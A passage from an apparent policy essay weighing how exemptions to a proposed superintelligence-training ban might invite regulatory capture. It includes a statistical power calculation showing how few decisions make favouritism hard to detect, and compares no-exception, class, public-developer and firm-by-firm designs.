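The draft treaty applies to governments as well as companies, so an American agency would need China's consent for a large training run. China would be very unlikely to agree to a more powerful American spying tool. The agency would then have to do without the model or build it in secret, and Scher and colleagues name covert state-backed projects as one of the main threats to their treaty.

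### Too few decisions to audit

USTR decided more than 50,000 requests for tariff exemptions, most of which the public never heard about. A regulator of general AI might decide ten, with journalists, legislators and rival companies watching each one. That scrutiny would make an obvious favour riskier. But such prominent decisions would also involve the most senior politicians, which would help companies with access to them, as Nvidia had during the dispute over chip licences.

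With so few decisions, researchers could not use statistics to check for favouritism. Suppose that a regulator approves 13% of applications from unconnected developers, about the average rate for the tariffs on Chinese goods, and 23% from connected developers with equally good cases. Researchers usually want a test with 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. They also want no more than a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. The number of decisions they need in each group is approximately:

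n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. With rates of 0.13 and 0.23, n is 7.85 × (0.1131 + 0.1771) ÷ 0.01, or about 228. The table gives the results for other gaps, assuming half the applicants are connected.

| Unconnected approval rate | Connected approval rate | Decisions needed in each group | Years needed at ten decisions a year |
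|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 18% | 819 | 164 |
| 13% | 23% | 228 | 46 |
| 13% | 33% | 66 | 13 |
| 13% | 53% | 18 | 4 |

The five-point gap is the lobbying advantage that Yan estimated for tariff exclusions. The calculation also assumes that connected and unconnected developers have equally good cases and that every decision is independent. In practice the same few companies would apply repeatedly, so researchers would need even more decisions.

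With ten applicants, five of them connected, an exact test for small samples would find a significant difference only if the regulator approved at least four more connected than unconnected developers. If the true approval rates were 23% for connected developers and 13% for unconnected ones, the chance of that would be about 0.6%. If the regulator instead approved two applicants at random, both would be connected 22% of the time, though critics would be suspicious of that result.

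Outsiders would therefore have to examine decisions one by one. Technical assessors who don't report to the deciding official could score each application against published tests, and lodge the score with a court or auditor before any politician saw it. If the regulator later published each score beside the decision, a single unexplained departure would be informative, regardless of how many companies applied. The refinery programme had a rough version of this system. EPA refused every petition for 2019, against the Energy Department's advice on nearly all of them, and the departure was obvious without a statistical test. However, companies would try to influence the scores instead.

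The regulator could also test its assessors by giving them the same application under different developers' names. Each application would then produce many judgements instead of one. If 46 assessors each judged ten applications, they would produce 460 judgements, roughly the total that the 10-point gap requires, though judgements by the same person would not be fully independent. Finding 46 qualified people would be difficult, and many of them would recognise a leading developer from its methods. The test would also not cover a minister who overruled the assessors.

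### Would a ban without exceptions last?

Refusing all exits would avoid these problems if the ban held, but Scher and colleagues admit that it might not. Leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere could decide that it was less risky to end the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. Allowing limited exits might ease some of the pressure to leave, much as Barron and Rakoff argue that the power to waive a law makes strict laws easier to pass. Exits also need not grow over time. Those for methyl bromide shrank as growers found substitutes, and the substitutes for general AI would be narrow tools that did the same jobs.

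A developer exempted from the ban would profit from its rivals' exclusion, which would give it both the money and the motive to defend the ban long after the danger had passed. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, says the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline industry, approved no new major carrier in 40 years. The column blames the airlines' control over the board. One example can't show that AI regulators would behave the same way, but exempt developers would have the same incentive as those airlines to keep competitors out.

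### Four designs compared

Influence would matter under any of the likely designs, but different people would benefit from it:

| Design | What officials would decide | Who could gain from influence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | Which systems the ban covers | Developers just outside the definition | Pressure to break or repeal the ban |
| Class exemptions | Which uses or sizes of model qualify | Industries that help write the description | General systems may pass as narrow ones |
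| Single public developer | Who runs it, supplies it and uses its models | Contractors and the governments in control | Great power in one institution |
| Firm-by-firm grants | Which developers may proceed | Connected developers and state agencies | Favours are easy to grant and hard to prove |

A ban with no exceptions leaves companies to fight over its definition, mostly in the legislature, and a looser definition would help every developer that met it. Officials could still give a company they liked an unofficial exit by ignoring its breaches. Harsh penalties might make this more tempting. The bill from Sanders and Casar provides for up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty", and officials may hesitate to impose either on a well-known company.

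Class exemptions work best when it is easy to check what qualifies. The draft treaty lets anyone train a model with fewer than 10²² operations without asking permission, so officials don't decide who is exempt. An exemption based on purpose is easier to abuse, because a developer could call a general chatbot "medical technology" if doctors used it. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that distinguishing harmless from dangerous AI is one of the difficulties in verifying a treaty.

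Limits on computing power also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model trained with 10²² operations two years from now would be as capable as one that takes nine times as many today. The treaty would restrict research that makes training more efficient, but officials would probably still have to lower the limit periodically, and companies would lobby against each change.

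With a single public developer, companies would have no exits to compete for, but they would compete to supply its chips, data centres and engineers. A US Senate bill reproduced on congress.wiki would have a government testing programme draw up options for overseeing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Public ownership would not by itself spread control widely. Scher and colleagues warn that if a private company built superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it, and the same could be true of a public body with a small board and secret operations. An international consortium would make it harder for one government to take control, but its members would have to agree on who could use the results.

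Firm-by-firm grants give officials the most opportunity to favour a particular company. They are also the most flexible option, and a regulator may need some flexibility when a useful system fits no exempt class. The draft treaty could keep most of that flexibility with less risk by limiting the Director-General's open-ended exceptions to training runs below 10²⁴ operations. Self-driving cars and medical tools could still qualify above that threshold as classes defined by published technical descriptions.

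For narrow tools, class exemptions are probably the best of the four options. For general systems, the choice between no exceptions and a single public developer depends on whether a broken ban or a concentration of power is the greater danger. Firm-by-firm exemptions are harder to defend for these systems, because the regulator would be least able to judge the applicants and most exposed to their pressure.
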